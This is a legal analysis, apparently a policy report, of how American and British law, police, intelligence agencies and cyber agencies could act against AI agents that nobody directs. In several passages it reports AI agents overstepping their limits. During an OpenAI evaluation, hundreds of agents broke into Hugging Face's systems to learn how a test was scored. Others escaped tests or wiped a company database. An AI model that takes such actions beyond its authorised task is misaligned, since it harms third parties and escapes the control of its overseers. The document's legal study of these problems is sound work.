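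The rules on damage distinguish more levels of fault. The most serious offence is knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage. Intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly causing damage is less serious, and intentionally breaking in and causing damage and loss, without being at fault for the damage, is the least serious. Congress thus relaxed the mental element for the damage but still required knowledge or intent for the act that leads to it.

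A prosecutor might try to charge the agent itself, because the Act's definition of "person" ends with the words "legal or other entity". The charge would almost certainly fail. Courts normally read a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, which here all refer to human beings or organisations, and the Act's main penalties are fines and prison.

Prosecutors would not lack evidence of purpose, because many of OpenAI's agents noted that Hugging Face lay outside their task. An employee who left such notes would have given prosecutors much of their case. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

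A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, but the guilty intention has to come from the employee. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, give the example of a hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After a few months the agent starts inflating the bills it sends to the government. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but nobody at the hospital has "knowingly and willfully" defrauded anyone. The staff were at worst negligent, which is not enough for this offence, and the hospital cannot be held to have intended fraud because of what its software did.

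The same lawyers suggest that legislatures could lower the mental element to negligence, or drop it, as American food and drug law already does for some offences by company officers. That would make it easier to convict a careless hospital, but there would still be no one to convict in a case where no hospital was involved.

*Autonomous Hacking* (Alston & Bird, 2026) applies the CFAA to three situations. A user who tells an agent to break into a computer is guilty, and the agent is the tool. If the user sets a vague goal for an agent with known hacking skills, a court may have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act. If neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the break-in, criminal intent is much harder to prove. As of the end of July 2026, no court had decided a criminal case about autonomous hacking.

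Prosecutors can answer a denial of knowledge with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A prosecutor would emphasise that OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring alert. But the company also repaired the affected system soon afterwards, so its conduct looks more like bad judgement than a decision not to find out.

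A civil case suggests that a court might also find intention in what a company does after being told to stop. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on behalf of Amazon's customers, alleging that the browser kept entering their accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. Alston & Bird explains that the judge granted a preliminary injunction and focused on what Perplexity did after Amazon's refusal, without asking whether a human had directed each visit. The appeals court has suspended the injunction while it considers the case. If the reasoning survives, a company that keeps running an agent after a clear warning will find it hard to plead ignorance, but an agent without a principal has no such company to warn.

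An early CFAA case is closer to the facts of an escape. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled machines across the country, and he had no effective way to stop it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The court held that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

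So a program that nobody can stop may still be the product of a crime, if its maker had the necessary intention when releasing it. This would cover a sealed agent whose maker built it to break into computers, but not an orphaned agent whose late owner gave it a lawful task, or an escaped agent whose developer expected it to stay inside a test.

### Patel, Blanche and the former prosecutors

When asked about autonomous hacks in September 2026, the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI both talked about people. Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters on 15 September that "if anybody associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that", and added that regulating AI was not the department's role (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). Two weeks later he opposed new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General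 Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026).

At a congressional hearing in mid-September, FBI director Kash Patel called the issue "the new frontier" and said that the FBI should pursue those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Tucker reports that he also said the FBI could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. By 24 September the FBI had announced no investigation into any of the incidents.

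Patel described a choice about resources, and the law does not require the FBI to draw the line there. The line is also hard to apply, because investigators can rarely tell whether an agent's maker had criminal intentions until they find the maker. If the FBI applied it literally, it would leave alone many of the cases in which the agent's origin is unknown.

Former Justice Department lawyers disagree about whether the developers could face charges. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins, and expected an agent's intention to be hard to attribute to them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told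 Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

The CFAA's text supports Raj and Bailey. Its main damage offences cover recklessness only in combination with intentional access, so reckless testing alone is not enough. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors should also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Victims can sue under the Act, but not over the negligent design of software, which suggests that Congress did not want to reach developers who were merely careless.

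Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, offers the best reply. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its models might do. The argument gets stronger with each new incident, but it conflates two kinds of knowledge. A developer may know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is now inside a particular company's server. Knowing only the general risk is closer to recklessness, unless the developer deliberately avoided finding out more.

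*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The Californian law also depends largely on knowing access, so the group will face much the same argument about who knew what.

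### Warrants at the start of an investigation

Everything so far concerns conviction. A judge has much less to decide when issuing a search warrant, and the case for police action depends on that difference.

Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* lets a judge issue a warrant for evidence of a crime, contraband, or property used to commit a crime. The judge must find probable cause "to search for and seize a person or property". Because of the words "or property", the application can name a server without naming a suspect. Probable cause is a modest standard, which the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* describes as a "fair probability", more than reasonable suspicion but less than proof that something is "more likely true than false".

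A break-in by an agent with no principal looks like any other break-in in its first days. Until 2026 practically every serious intrusion had a person behind it, and FBI agents can fairly rely on that experience in an affidavit. During the five days in July between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, investigators had a victim but did not know whose model was responsible. If they had traced the activity to a server in Virginia, a judge would have had little reason to refuse a warrant and would not have needed to rule out the possibility that nobody intended the break-in.

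Since December 2016 the rule has also let a judge in one district authorise officers to search a computer elsewhere over the internet in two situations. The first is when somebody has used technology to conceal where the computer is. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) traces this change to the growing number of people who communicate anonymously. The second is when officers are investigating the CFAA's damage offences and the damaged computers are in five or more of the 94 federal districts. An agent that copied itself onto hacked computers around the country would fit the second situation well, but an agent that paid for its servers would not, because it would not have damaged them. It might still have concealed their location, which is the first situation.

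The basis for a warrant weakens as investigators learn more. Suppose the FBI establishes that the agent escaped from a test, that its developer never intended a break-in, and that nobody has taken it over since. Investigators now have little reason to believe that anyone committed the offence in the original affidavit. The escape may involve another crime, such as an employee deliberately letting the agent out, but they would need evidence of it. Officers have at most 14 days to carry out an ordinary search warrant, so a long operation needs a series of them, each with a fresh affidavit. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), an officer may not mislead the judge with deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and lower courts have extended this to leaving out important facts. The police may therefore lose their search powers by proving that the agent has no principal.

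In practice the loss might take a while to show. Judges hear warrant applications without an opposing party, and the usual challenge comes later, from a defendant who wants to keep evidence out of a trial. If the FBI only wants to stop an agent, there may never be a trial. The hosting company could ask a court to return its equipment, but it may not want to keep the customer. It could also have consented to the search at the start, because police need no warrant when someone with authority over a machine consents.

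### Botnets from Coreflood to Gootloader

Coreflood was a malicious program that recorded keystrokes and stole banking passwords. Infected computers connected to command servers and carried out the commands they received. Krebs on Security (2011) put the number of infected computers at about 378,000 by 2008, and the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department moves to disable malicious software* (2011) reported a total of more than two million over the botnet's life.

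In April 2011 the government filed a civil complaint in federal court in Connecticut against 13 "John Does", the name American courts use for unidentified defendants. It accused them of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. The Justice Department also obtained search warrants for servers and a warrant to seize the 29 internet domains the operators used. More unusually, the government obtained a temporary restraining order that let it replace the criminals' servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the replacement server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood from running.

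The order let the FBI disable the program but not uninstall it, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*, so the command to disable it had to be sent again whenever it restarted. The court later extended the arrangement in a preliminary injunction, and the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction* (2011) reports that the botnet had shrunk considerably by then.

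In the Coreflood case, a court let officials send commands to hundreds of thousands of private computers without knowing who had infected them. But the government still had to allege that someone had, because the statutes it used allow an injunction when a "person" is committing fraud or unlawful interception. It could meet that requirement by suing John Does, who are real people whose names are unknown. If it had alleged that no person was responsible, it would have had no defendant and no fraud for the court to enjoin.

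The newer operations rely more on Rule 41, which focuses on the machines rather than the criminals. In 2021 the FBI used the rule's provision on damaged computers to get into Microsoft Exchange email servers and remove back doors that hackers had left, according to its affidavit for the Justice Department (2021). The same approach worked against PlugX, a spying program that the Justice Department attributes to hackers sponsored by China. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant identifies the case only as the search and seizure of "computers in the United States infected with PlugX malware".

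Between August 2024 and January 2025, nine such warrants let the FBI delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. SecurityWeek notes that the owners did not know, and that the FBI had first tested the commands to check that they did no harm. Rule 41 mentions seizing or copying information but not deleting it. Judges have nevertheless accepted deletion as part of a seizure.

PlugX is a better precedent for an orphaned agent than its official description suggests, because the hackers appear to have abandoned part of the network. Researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over an address that infected computers were still contacting for orders, and the operation used this access to tell the program to delete itself. The FBI could therefore act against software that the hackers had apparently left running. The warrants still rested on a crime, because people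 had deliberately infected the computers, and abandoning them later did not undo that crime.

Two operations in 2026 follow the same pattern. On 31 August, American and European authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet that had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that officials named nobody as its operator. Sality had no central server, since infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, used that design to make the network drop its own members, cutting off more than 15,000 computers. In November, with court authorisation, the FBI and its partners removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader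 Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), the people behind it sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, whose attacks cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

Sality is technically the closest to an agent that spreads copies of itself, and it took years of international work to bring down. Its operator was unknown but clearly existed, and CrowdStrike thought the main motive was money. An agent could also be harder to disable than any of these programs. Coreflood and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the right address, but an agent that pursues its own goal may not depend on outside commands. The FBI would then have to remove each copy itself or persuade the host to do it.

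### The British statutes

British law reaches much the same position through more statutes. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, "a person is guilty" of an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 3, on impairing computers, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act was unauthorised. A developer who honestly believed that an agent was attacking a fictional target would probably lack that knowledge. In British statutes, "person" includes companies and unincorporated groups, but nothing extends it to software.

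The police in England and Wales can get a search warrant without naming a suspect, but, as in America, there has to be an offence. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a magistrate needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an indictable offence, meaning one serious enough for the Crown Court, and that valuable evidence is on the premises. Officers lawfully inside can seize equipment to stop anyone altering or destroying evidence, and taking a server away also stops whatever is running on it. A data centre holds other people's information in confidence, so the police will often have to apply to a circuit judge under a stricter procedure.

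Police can interfere with machines at a distance under Part III of the Police Act 1997. The Act makes interference with property lawful if a senior officer, such as a chief constable, authorises it, believing it necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and proportionate. The authorisation covers specified action against specified property, so it need not be addressed to anyone. Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, police who want to hack a device for information generally need an equipment interference warrant instead. That restriction applies only when the purpose is to obtain information, so officers who only want to disable a program can still use the 1997 Act.

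The 1997 Act otherwise seems well suited to an agent without a principal, but its definition of serious crime is an obstacle. The conduct must constitute an offence. It must also either involve violence, substantial financial gain or "a large number of persons in pursuit of a common purpose", or be grave enough that a first-time adult offender could expect at least three years in prison. The 700 or so OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face certainly had a common purpose, but they do not seem to meet the "large number of persons" test because they were not persons.

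The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads on major cybercrime, has the same limit. The Crime and Courts Act 2013 tasks it with combating organised and serious crime and gathering intelligence about crime of any kind. It could investigate an unexplained intrusion as soon as a victim reported it, and its officers could in good faith suspect a human culprit for weeks. If it then found that nobody had intended the break-in, it could pass on what it knew and ask the hosting company to switch the machine off, but it would need evidence of a different crime to force the company to comply.

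## The view that intelligence services can treat the agent as a national security threat

Police lose most of their powers once they find that nobody committed an offence. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, can still act because its job is to protect national security, and a threat to national security need not be a crime. Its officers do not need a suspect, though they cannot arrest anyone. On this view, an agent that could shut down a power grid is as much a threat as a human saboteur, so the services that deal with saboteurs can deal with it too.

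British law supports this view much better than American law does. In both countries, though, permission to spy on an agent is separate from permission to disable it.

### McCallum's two speeches

In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, said in his annual public speech on threats to Britain that MI5 needed to "scope out" the risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, was mainly about terrorism and hostile states.

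The House of Lords Library reproduces the passage in a briefing for a debate that the speech prompted. McCallum said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to. He expected MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to be thinking about what "defending the realm" might require in future.

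McCallum was thus treating unintended harm as MI5's business. He did not say that MI5 had legal authority over such a system, and in the passage he cited no statute and announced no operation. Officials need little legal power to think about a future risk. The AI Security Institute did not even have a statute of its own, although the government had said in January 2025 that it intended to provide one.

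He went further on 13 October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), he said humans had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which brings in specialists from the National Crime Agency, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (GCHQ's cyber defence arm). The same day, OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that more incidents might come to light.

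The new centre will write assessments that draw on all available sources, secret and public, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). It is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed account. MI5 can do that work if the subject falls within its remit, but the centre gives it no new power to interfere with servers.

Most of what McCallum said about AI concerned people who misuse it. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that the misuse he worried about most was terrorists developing biological weapons, and lists the risk from AI itself separately. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, welcomed the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), but she too was thinking of militant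 groups that use AI for propaganda. MI5 clearly has authority over terrorists who use AI, but its authority over an agent that nobody is using depends on a 1989 statute.

### Section 1 of the Security Service Act

Section 1(2) of the *Security Service Act 1989* gives MI5 the function of protecting national security, in particular against threats from espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and actions "intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy". The Act does not define national security.

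The argument for including an agent without a principal begins with the words "in particular", which normally introduce examples. MI5's *Law and Governance* likewise describes the list as "some examples" of the threats MI5 deals with. Courts have also read "national security" broadly. In *Rehman*, a 2001 deportation case, Lord Hoffmann described it as the security of the United Kingdom and its people, and left ministers to judge what endangers it. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that threats to national security can be hard to define in advance. Unlike the next subsection, section 1(2) does not require the threat to come from a person. An agent disabling hospitals would endanger people in Britain even if nobody had sent it.

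The argument against this view is that the examples all describe things people do, usually on purpose, and the one about democracy expressly requires intention. A court could therefore read "national security" as covering only threats of that kind. If every grave danger counted, MI5 would also be responsible for floods and influenza, and it is hard to believe that Parliament intended that.

The broader reading is more convincing, at least when the danger is grave. MI5's methods were developed for opponents that hide and adapt, and an agent, unlike a flood, may do both. The examples can fairly limit MI5 to dangers of that type without requiring a human intention behind each one. A less severe incident, such as an agent wiping a small company's database, as happened at PocketOS, would be a problem for the company and its insurers rather than for MI5.

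MI5 could also easily justify acting at first. While nobody knows where an agent came from, officers can reasonably suspect a foreign state, and espionage and sabotage are among the threats MI5 is responsible for countering. That suspicion weakens if the evidence points to an accident, as does the basis for a police warrant. But MI5 can still rely on its general function of protecting national security, and the police have no comparable ground.

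The Act's economic function is much narrower. Section 1(3) lets MI5 safeguard Britain's economic well-being only against "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", meaning outside the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. An agent that drained money from British savers but did too little damage to threaten national security would not by itself fall within this function, because it is not a person.

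The word "actions" helps a little, because if a laboratory in California let the agent escape, the threat arguably comes from the laboratory's actions, even if it intended no harm. The same argument would cover a sealed agent only if its maker lives abroad. It is strained for an orphaned agent whose foreign owner died years ago, since the owner no longer acts or intends anything. MI5 may also support the police against serious crime under section 1(4), but that requires an offence.

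### GCHQ and MI6

GCHQ's remit fits software better because it covers equipment. Section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ the function of monitoring, using or interfering with "electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions and any equipment producing such emissions". A server produces emissions whether or not a human is in charge of the program running on it.

GCHQ may do this only for three purposes: national security, "with particular reference to the defence and foreign policies" of the government; economic well-being, in relation to persons outside the British Islands; and support for preventing or detecting serious crime. For an agent with nobody behind it, national security is the only purpose GCHQ can safely rely on. The reference to defence and foreign policy emphasises those matters without excluding others, but it makes GCHQ a more natural choice for an agent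 spread over several countries than for one confined to a single data centre in Britain.

MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has the least suitable remit. Both of its functions under the 1994 Act concern "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". It could find out what a foreign laboratory knew about an escaped agent, or whether a foreign government had taken control of it, but would have trouble justifying an operation against the agent alone. In early December 2026 the head of MI6 warned that AI could threaten human control, Gulf News reported in *Could AI escape human control?*. Under the Act, however, MI6 can deal with that threat only through the people connected with it.

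### Warrants to watch and warrants to disable

The Computer Misuse Act applies to spies too, so intelligence officers need specific authority to break into a computer.

To gather information, the intelligence services normally use a targeted equipment interference warrant under Part 5 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The warrant is addressed to the head of the intelligence service, so it works without cooperation from the agent or its owner. A minister must consider the warrant proportionate and necessary for national security or one of two other purposes. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. In an urgent case, the approval can come up to three working days after the warrant is issued.

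The warrant can relate to the equipment of a particular person or organisation, but section 101 of the 2016 Act, *Subject-matter of warrants*, also allows warrants that name no one. A warrant can cover equipment that is being, or may be, used for a particular activity, but it must describe the activity. Officials could describe it as running copies of a certain model on hijacked accounts. A warrant can also cover equipment in several locations that is relevant to a single investigation. It then has to describe only as many of the locations as is reasonably practicable, which is useful against an agent that keeps moving.

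But an equipment interference warrant must be for obtaining communications, data about the equipment or other information. GCHQ could use one to read an agent's messages, copy its memory and find out where else it was running, but not to delete the agent. Telecommunications operators served with the warrant must help carry it out, but only to obtain information.

To disable an agent, the services must rely on the 1994 Act. Section 5 makes interference with property lawful if the Secretary of State has authorised it by warrant. The minister must think the action necessary to help MI5, MI6 or GCHQ carry out its functions, be satisfied that it is proportionate, and consider whether other means would work. The minister must also apply the serious crime test that restricts the police if the purpose is to fight serious crime in Britain, but need not identify any offence if the purpose is national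 security. This is the strongest legal point in favour of the intelligence services, because MI5 could have a server wiped when the police no longer had authority to act.

But the warrant must specify the action and the property. In *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), the High Court contrasted that requirement with the "very broad" powers in the 2016 Act. It also noted that section 5 still governs hacking meant to disrupt or destroy a target. The court ruled out general warrants. Officers must be able to tell from the warrant itself which property it covers, without deciding for themselves.

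A warrant for three identified servers would pass that test, and one for "any computer the agent may reach" would almost certainly fail. A warrant for every machine running software with a particular digital fingerprint is harder to classify. It leaves officers little discretion, but it could cover thousands of computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. If it failed, officials would need new warrants as new copies appeared, and the agent could copy itself faster than they could get them. In an urgent case a senior official can sign a warrant with the minister's express permission, but it lapses after five working days unless the minister renews it.

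British law is looser for machines abroad, so GCHQ may find it easier to disable a copy of the agent on a foreign server than one in Britain. Under section 7, the Secretary of State can authorise acts outside the British Islands for which the people involved would otherwise be liable in the United Kingdom. The authorisation can cover a whole operation or a general description of acts, and it extends to work that staff do in Britain on equipment they believe to be overseas. Section 7 applies to the functions of GCHQ and MI6 but not MI5, and it gives no protection from the law of the country where the server is.

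### The FBI and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

The United States has no separate domestic intelligence service. The FBI does that work alongside policing, and Congress has barred the CIA from police powers and internal security functions. The FBI relies mainly on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) for national security surveillance inside the country. The Act requires a judge on a special court to find probable cause that the target is a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power".

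FISA's definition of a foreign power covers foreign governments, factions of foreign nations, entities that foreign governments control, foreign political organisations, groups engaged in international terrorism, and groups that spread weapons of mass destruction. An agent without a principal is not a government and does not work for one. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that cooperated in July might count as a group, but they were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, and terrorism under FISA requires violent or dangerous acts that appear intended to intimidate a population or influence a government.

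Under FISA, an "agent of a foreign power" must be a "person", which includes any "group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". As with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a government lawyer could try to fit an AI system under "entity". But this would gain little, because the lawyer would still have to show that the entity acts for a foreign power or does one of a few other listed things, such as spreading weapons of mass destruction. FISA would work well if a foreign state had taken the agent over, but the agent would then have a principal.

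In 2004, Congress expanded the definition of "agent of a foreign power" to cover foreigners engaged in international terrorism, even if the FBI could find no foreign power behind them. This "lone wolf" provision lapsed in March 2020. It suggests that Congress could write a similar rule for AI, and that Congress thought the ordinary definition did not cover a lone actor with no foreign backing.

The FBI may need a FISA order to watch an agent even if software has no privacy of its own, because an agent that trades, negotiates or answers customers constantly exchanges messages with people. If the FBI reads those messages without the consent of anyone involved, it is intercepting people's communications and the usual restrictions apply. In some cases the FBI needs no order. For example, if a hacked company lets investigators monitor the agent's traffic with its own servers, the company's consent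 is usually enough.

The rules for opening an investigation are more flexible. The Attorney General's guidelines of 2008 let the FBI investigate threats to national security, which they define as international terrorism, espionage, sabotage and computer intrusions on behalf of foreign powers, plus "other matters determined by the Attorney General". This last category is the closest American equivalent to the British "in particular". Any matter the Attorney General adds must be consistent with Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, which defines intelligence work largely in terms of foreign governments, organisations and persons. Even if the Attorney General added rogue AI, the FBI could investigate it but would gain no new power to intercept, search or delete.

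### Cyber Command

Cyber Command, the U.S. military command for cyber operations, has the skills to disable an agent and fairly broad authority to use them abroad. Section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code provides for military cyber operations, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies, "including in response to malicious cyber activity" by a foreign power. The word "including" suggests that the opponent need not be a foreign power. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had disrupted TrickBot, a botnet run by Russian-speaking criminals. With the president's approval, Cyber Command could probably also act against an agent on foreign servers that nobody was directing.

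In 2018 Congress authorized the president in advance to direct military campaigns in cyberspace, but only against sustained cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. An agent without a principal belongs to none of those countries, so an operation against it would have to rest on the more general wording of section 394 or on the president's constitutional powers.

The military faces much tighter limits inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Another statute requires rules that bar troops from directly participating in searches and seizures. The military may give the FBI expert advice and lend it equipment, but the FBI would need its own authority for the operation.

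A government lawyer might answer that when nobody has broken the law, switching off an agent does not "execute the laws". But that argument leaves the military without a clear legal basis for entering a private company's computers. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman take over steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. A court would probably want clearer words than section 394's before it let soldiers wipe a server in Virginia.

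The European Union cannot fill such a gap because its treaties leave national security to the member states, whose laws vary. For example, the statute governing Germany's domestic intelligence service deals mainly with people's political efforts against the constitutional order and with activities for foreign powers, so it is harder to apply to an agent without a principal than the British Act is.

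### Users, developers and the civil liberties objection

An AI agent has no right to privacy, but monitoring it can violate the privacy of the people who use it. Reading everything that an orphaned customer-service agent sends and receives means reading its customers' messages. The objection extends to more people when officials want to act early. If software that may escape human control is a threat to national security, MI5 could claim a reason to watch the engineers who might release it or the hobbyists who download open models. The 2016 Act adds to the worry because a warrant can cover equipment that "may be" used for an activity.

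MI5 has interpreted its remit broadly before. In the 1970s and early 1980s it kept files on Harriet Harman and Patricia Hewitt because they worked for a civil liberties group that it considered subversive. They complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which found that the surveillance violated their right to privacy because it had no proper legal basis. Parliament passed the Security Service Act partly in response to such complaints. In the United States, Congress enacted FISA after investigators revealed that the FBI had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress wanted FISA's definitions to be narrow, which is partly why they fit an AI agent badly.

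Defenders of the services reply that a broad remit is tolerable because officers still need a warrant for anything intrusive. MI5 cites oversight by the Home Secretary, who personally signs the warrants for its most intrusive work, and by judicial commissioners and a committee of Parliament. The director general must also ensure that MI5 obtains only the information necessary for its functions, a duty that the European Court of Human Rights described in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Agencies may also have to justify their use of hacking warrants with regard to the government's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice*.

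These safeguards would probably stop a plan to hack everyone who had downloaded a certain model, because a commissioner could hardly find it proportionate. They are less effective if MI5's remit widens gradually. Officials judge whether information is necessary against MI5's functions, so a broader idea of national security makes more information necessary. No one argues the opposing side before the commissioners, and judges tend to defer to ministers on what is dangerous.

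Oversight has also been slow. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval of warrants. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully for years.

British safeguards are weaker for disabling an agent than for surveillance, although critics usually concentrate on surveillance. A judicial commissioner must approve the warrant that lets GCHQ read what is on a server. A section 5 warrant to wipe the same server needs only the minister's approval, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews it afterwards. If the server also holds the records of an unrelated customer of the hosting company, such as a dentist, that review cannot restore them.

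## The view that cyber agencies and existing emergency powers are enough

On this view, a harmful agent is in practice a cyber incident like any other. A company that finds an intruder on its network can disconnect the affected machines, cancel the stolen passwords and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. It needs no warrant, because the machines are its own, and it doesn't have to know who the intruder is. Governments already have agencies that help with such incidents, and if one grew too large for those agencies, ministers could use the emergency laws they keep for floods and wars.

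The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published evidence for this view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert issued on 1 December 2026. CISA reported numerous break-ins in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents made the attackers faster but exploited the same weaknesses as before, so CISA recommended familiar precautions, such as installing security updates promptly and keeping machines off the open internet. People were behind these attacks, but an up-to-date server is just as hard to enter for an agent without a principal.

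In October 2026, CISA and two other US federal bodies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. *Key Practices* uses the government's new term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" or SI, and defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition well.

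Both the definition and the advice still assume that an agent has an operator. The ten practices include monitoring agents, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want senior executives to decide when a halted project may restart. All ten practices are voluntary. A developer could prevent many escapes by following them all, but an orphaned agent has no operator to carry them out.

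### CISA's powers

Most of what CISA does for private companies depends on their consent. Its main operational statute, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* in the U.S. Code, lets it send teams to hunt for intruders and help a victim recover, but only "upon request". CISA may also share warnings and recommend security measures. The statute expressly makes joining its information-sharing scheme voluntary for companies. If an agent got into a hospital's network, CISA could help find and remove it once the hospital asked.

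CISA can give orders inside the federal government. Title 44 of the U.S. Code provides for "binding operational directives to agencies", which CISA issues on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security. These directives don't apply to national security systems. In February 2026 CISA used a related power to issue an emergency directive about flaws in Cisco networking equipment. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026), civilian agencies had to list their affected systems by the end of 26 February and install the fixes by 5 p.m. the next day. An emergency directive can also cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency.

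These powers suit an agent without a principal quite well, because they depend on a threat to federal systems and not on anyone's guilt. CISA could order every civilian agency to block the agent's traffic and disconnect infected machines that night, but it could not give a bank the same order. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called its new June 2026 directive on security updates "a mandate for federal agencies" and only encouraged everyone else to do the same, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026).

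CISA has one notable power to compel private companies, but it is very narrow. If its analysts find a water company's pump controller exposed to the internet and can't tell which company owns it, CISA can subpoena the internet provider for the owner's details. The device must relate to critical infrastructure and have a specific security weakness, and each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices. Home computers and phones are excluded. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the agency can demand only the subscriber's name, address, length and type of service, and telephone or other identifying number. CISA must then warn the owner, who is free to ignore the warning.

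Congress designed CISA's subpoena power to find potential victims. It usually wouldn't cover an agent's rented server, because the server needn't have a security weakness or any connection with critical infrastructure. Even if the server qualified, CISA could not demand the customer's payment details. The subpoena statute borrows its categories from an older law on police access to subscriber records, but leaves out the one for bank and card details. If an agent opened its account under a false name, the payment record might be the best lead.

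A 2022 law also requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, under rules that CISA must write, and lets CISA subpoena companies that fail to report. These reports can alert CISA to an agent, but CISA has no general power to make a hosting company switch off a server or to make an AI developer withdraw a model. It can ask, and a company with a dangerous intruder on its machines will often cooperate. A host may refuse, however, if all it sees is a paying customer or if it fears being sued for disconnecting the wrong one.

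### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute

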